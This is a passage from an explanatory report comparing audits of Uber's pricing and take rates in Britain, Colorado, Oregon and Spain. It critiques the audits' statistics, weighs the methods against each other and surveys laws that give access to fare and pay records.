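Averaging the take rates of individual trips can also understate Uber's share of total fares. Suppose Uber keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare. The mean take rate is 25 percent, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 percent. The British records showed this pattern, with higher take rates on trips that cost passengers more per minute. The amount Uber kept per hour that drivers spent on trips rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Uber has to pay other costs from this amount, so it is not profit. If the figures are not adjusted for inflation, rising prices would account for a good part of the increase.

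The records have weaknesses. Uber's files contained no trip number to link fares with payments, so the researchers matched them by time. They had no usable fares for the year before upfront pricing because Uber had changed what the fare field meant. They also used the fare before any promotion. If Uber discounts a £20 fare to £16 and pays the driver £14, its take rate is 30 percent based on the original fare but 12.5 percent based on what the passenger paid. Uber deducts promotions when calculating its own weekly averages for drivers.

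### Could drivers still predict their pay?

Drivers complained that they could no longer predict from experience what a trip would pay. To test this, Binns and colleagues trained linear regressions on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in other years. The table gives R² for some of these models. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average pay for every trip.

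| Year predicted | Trained on the same year | Trained on the year before | Trained on 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 2020 | 0.92 | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| 2021 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 2022 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2023 | 0.86 | −54.02 | 0.79 |
| 2024 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The model trained on 2022 data failed completely in 2023, the year Uber changed its pricing. Binns and colleagues conclude that old patterns no longer predicted pay. They add that drivers might gradually learn the new patterns, since a model trained on 2023 data worked well in 2024.

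The last column casts doubt on the first conclusion. A model trained on 2017 data predicted pay in 2023 and 2024 at least as well as in 2021 and 2022, so much of the old relationship between a trip and its pay must have survived. The −54 also looks too extreme to result from new prices alone, because it means the typical error was more than seven times the standard deviation of pay. If that standard deviation were £8, the model would typically have been wrong by about £59 a trip.

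Errors that large often occur when an input to the model changes meaning or scale. The fare field in Uber's files changed in February 2022 and changed back a year later, but the study does not establish whether this field or a similar one caused the failure. Dropping the inputs one at a time would help identify the cause.

### What the British study can say about causes

Upfront pricing made take rates variable, but Binns and colleagues do not claim to have isolated its effect on pay, waiting or predictability. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time, and drivers may have changed how they worked. Uber had introduced the system throughout Britain by the summer of 2023, so no region still used the old system and could serve as a comparison.

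The 258 drivers are also a small part of Uber's British workforce of about 100,000. They had signed up with a group that campaigns for drivers, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most. The sample was 96 percent men, close to the figure for licensed private-hire drivers in London, but its members were somewhat younger than those drivers. Similarity in age and sex does not establish that the sample's earnings were typical.

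### Take rates in Colorado and Oregon

Calacci and colleagues built their web tool, FairFare, with a union in Colorado that wanted evidence for a transparency law. They first considered asking passengers to scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid, but drivers warned that they could lose their accounts if a passenger complained. The researchers instead used Argyle, a company that retrieves workers' pay records once the workers link their accounts. They checked Argyle's data by taking several rides with one researcher driving and another as the passenger.

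The 45 drivers supplied data on 76,625 Uber rides from 2017 to 2024. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, including a $2.82 tip, and Uber's fees averaged $7.44. The study reports an average take rate of 30 percent. Dividing the average fee by the average price without the tip gives 34 percent, which would be consistent with Uber taking a larger share of expensive rides. Drivers guessed that Uber took 55 percent and thought 21 percent would be fair.

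In FairFare's data, the take rate peaked at about 44 percent in 2021–2022 and fell to about 24 percent in 2024. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School found that Uber's take rate instead rose from 32 percent in 2022 to 42 percent by the end of 2024. Colorado may have differed from the rest of the country, and with only 45 drivers, a change in who drove most could shift the average. The two analyses may also have counted fees differently. FairFare's figures are therefore poor evidence of a national trend.

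Consumer Reports compared the receipts of passengers and drivers who had volunteered together in Portland, so it did not need account data. On one driver's six trips, passengers paid about $126 before tips and government fees. The driver got $66.73 and Uber got $58.41, or 46 percent. Uber objected that the drivers were only a few feet from their passengers, which reduced their pay for the distance to the pickup. But Princeton's Workers' Algorithm Observatory found that Uber took 44 percent in a separate set of Oregon trips. Unless those drivers also had unusually short pickups, the short distances in Portland explain little of Uber's 46 percent share. Uber also raised an objection about insurance, which applies to both figures.

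### Automated fare requests in Spain

Eticas' *Adversarial audit of ride-hailing platforms* (2023) used automated requests to compare Uber with its competitors Cabify and Bolt. From October 2021 to January 2022, the auditors requested fares every 10 minutes on 15 routes in Madrid and Andalusia. They made about 13,000 requests for each route and company, far more than volunteers could have made.

On five Madrid routes, Eticas found a correlation of between 0.56 and 0.66 between Uber's and Bolt's fares, though their average fares were often far apart. For one trip across Madrid, Uber charged €14.00 and Bolt €21.00. Eticas took the correlation as a sign that the algorithms were colluding, but two companies that independently raise fares at rush hour would also have correlated prices. A better test would remove the usual pattern for each hour and day, then check whether one company's unexpected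 price changes followed the other's.

The audit's second result, that fares per kilometer were higher in poorer neighborhoods, has even weaker support. It is based on one set of fares for 20 short routes. The correlation between income and Uber's price per kilometer was only −0.11. Eticas reports this as significant (p = 0.009), but with 20 routes, a correlation of that size has a p-value of about 0.6. For Cabify and Bolt, the reported correlations imply p-values of roughly 0.1 and 0.25, so none of the three is significant at the usual threshold.

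Eticas had planned to use passengers' own records for this test. In June 2022, it asked Uber passengers in Madrid to download their data and send it in, but too few did. The British researchers relied on a similar legal right and succeeded because an organization that drivers already trusted handled the requests for them.

### Which method suits which question

The methods differ mainly in whether the auditor can choose the trip and whether the data include the driver's side of it.

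| Question | Automated requests | Volunteers' quotes | Drivers' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people see different prices for the same ride? | yes, on accounts the auditor controls | yes | no, only one passenger took each trip |
| Does the price depend on who is asking? | only if the auditor varies the accounts' histories | only with repeated quotes from each person | no |
| Would a taxi cost less? | yes, with a taxi fare for the same trip | yes, with a taxi fare for the same trip | only through a model |
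| What share does the platform keep? | no | only with the driver's receipt | yes, if they include the passenger's fare |
| What do drivers earn per hour logged in? | no | no | yes, if they include waiting time |

Automated requests give the auditor the most control, but new accounts without a travel history may not get the same offers as real customers. Volunteers have real histories, but they make mistakes and cannot request a fare every five seconds for two weeks. Drivers' records cover years of work, but only for drivers who are willing to share them.

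None of these audits tested whether pay differs by race or health insurance. Binns and colleagues collected age and gender, but not race. FairFare can send drivers a survey and link the answers to their trips, so a future version could ask about both. With 45 drivers, though, it could detect only very large gaps.

Privacy is a problem for every method that relies on volunteers. Uber identified people in Consumer Reports' anonymized data by matching their quotes to its own records. Drivers have more to lose than passengers if a platform identifies them, and a trip's time and place can be enough to identify the driver.

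### Laws that give access to fares and pay

By late 2026, few laws gave anyone both the fare and the driver's pay for the same trip.

| Place | Who can get records of individual trips | Passenger's fare | Driver's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | anyone | yes | yes |
| Chicago | anyone | yes, rounded | no |
| Colorado | the driver and passenger on the trip | yes | yes |
| Britain and the European Union | drivers who request their own data | sometimes, as in Uber's British files | yes |

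Colorado's law, which the governor signed in June 2024, requires platforms to tell drivers what the passenger paid and what the driver received, according to Plural Policy's *Transportation Network Company Transparency* (2024). Platforms must also tell passengers how much of their payment went to the driver, and show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip, according to Colorado House Democrats. The state receives some data, such as total mileage, but researchers don't automatically get data on individual trips. However, either the passenger or the driver can now supply both the fare and the driver's pay, so an auditor in Colorado could calculate take rates from receipts alone, without using Argyle or gathering volunteers in person. Union organizers credited FairFare with influencing the bill's wording and helping it pass.

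Washington State also requires platforms to disclose information about rides, according to Calacci and colleagues. In Britain, Uber began showing drivers a weekly average take rate around the end of 2024, but a weekly average of 25 percent can include trips on which Uber kept half the fare. Spain gives workers a right to know the rules behind algorithms that affect their working conditions. This right does not cover trip records, and Eticas still found drivers who did not know how the platforms penalized them or handled their tips.

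The newest American laws restrict pricing rather than requiring companies to open their records. Connecticut and Maryland banned some forms of personalized pricing in 2026, and California, Pennsylvania and New York were considering broader bans, according to WSOC-TV. Regulators enforcing such a ban on ride-hailing would have the same difficulty as Consumer Reports, because showing that two passengers paid different fares because of who they were would require knowing what information the platform used for each quote.
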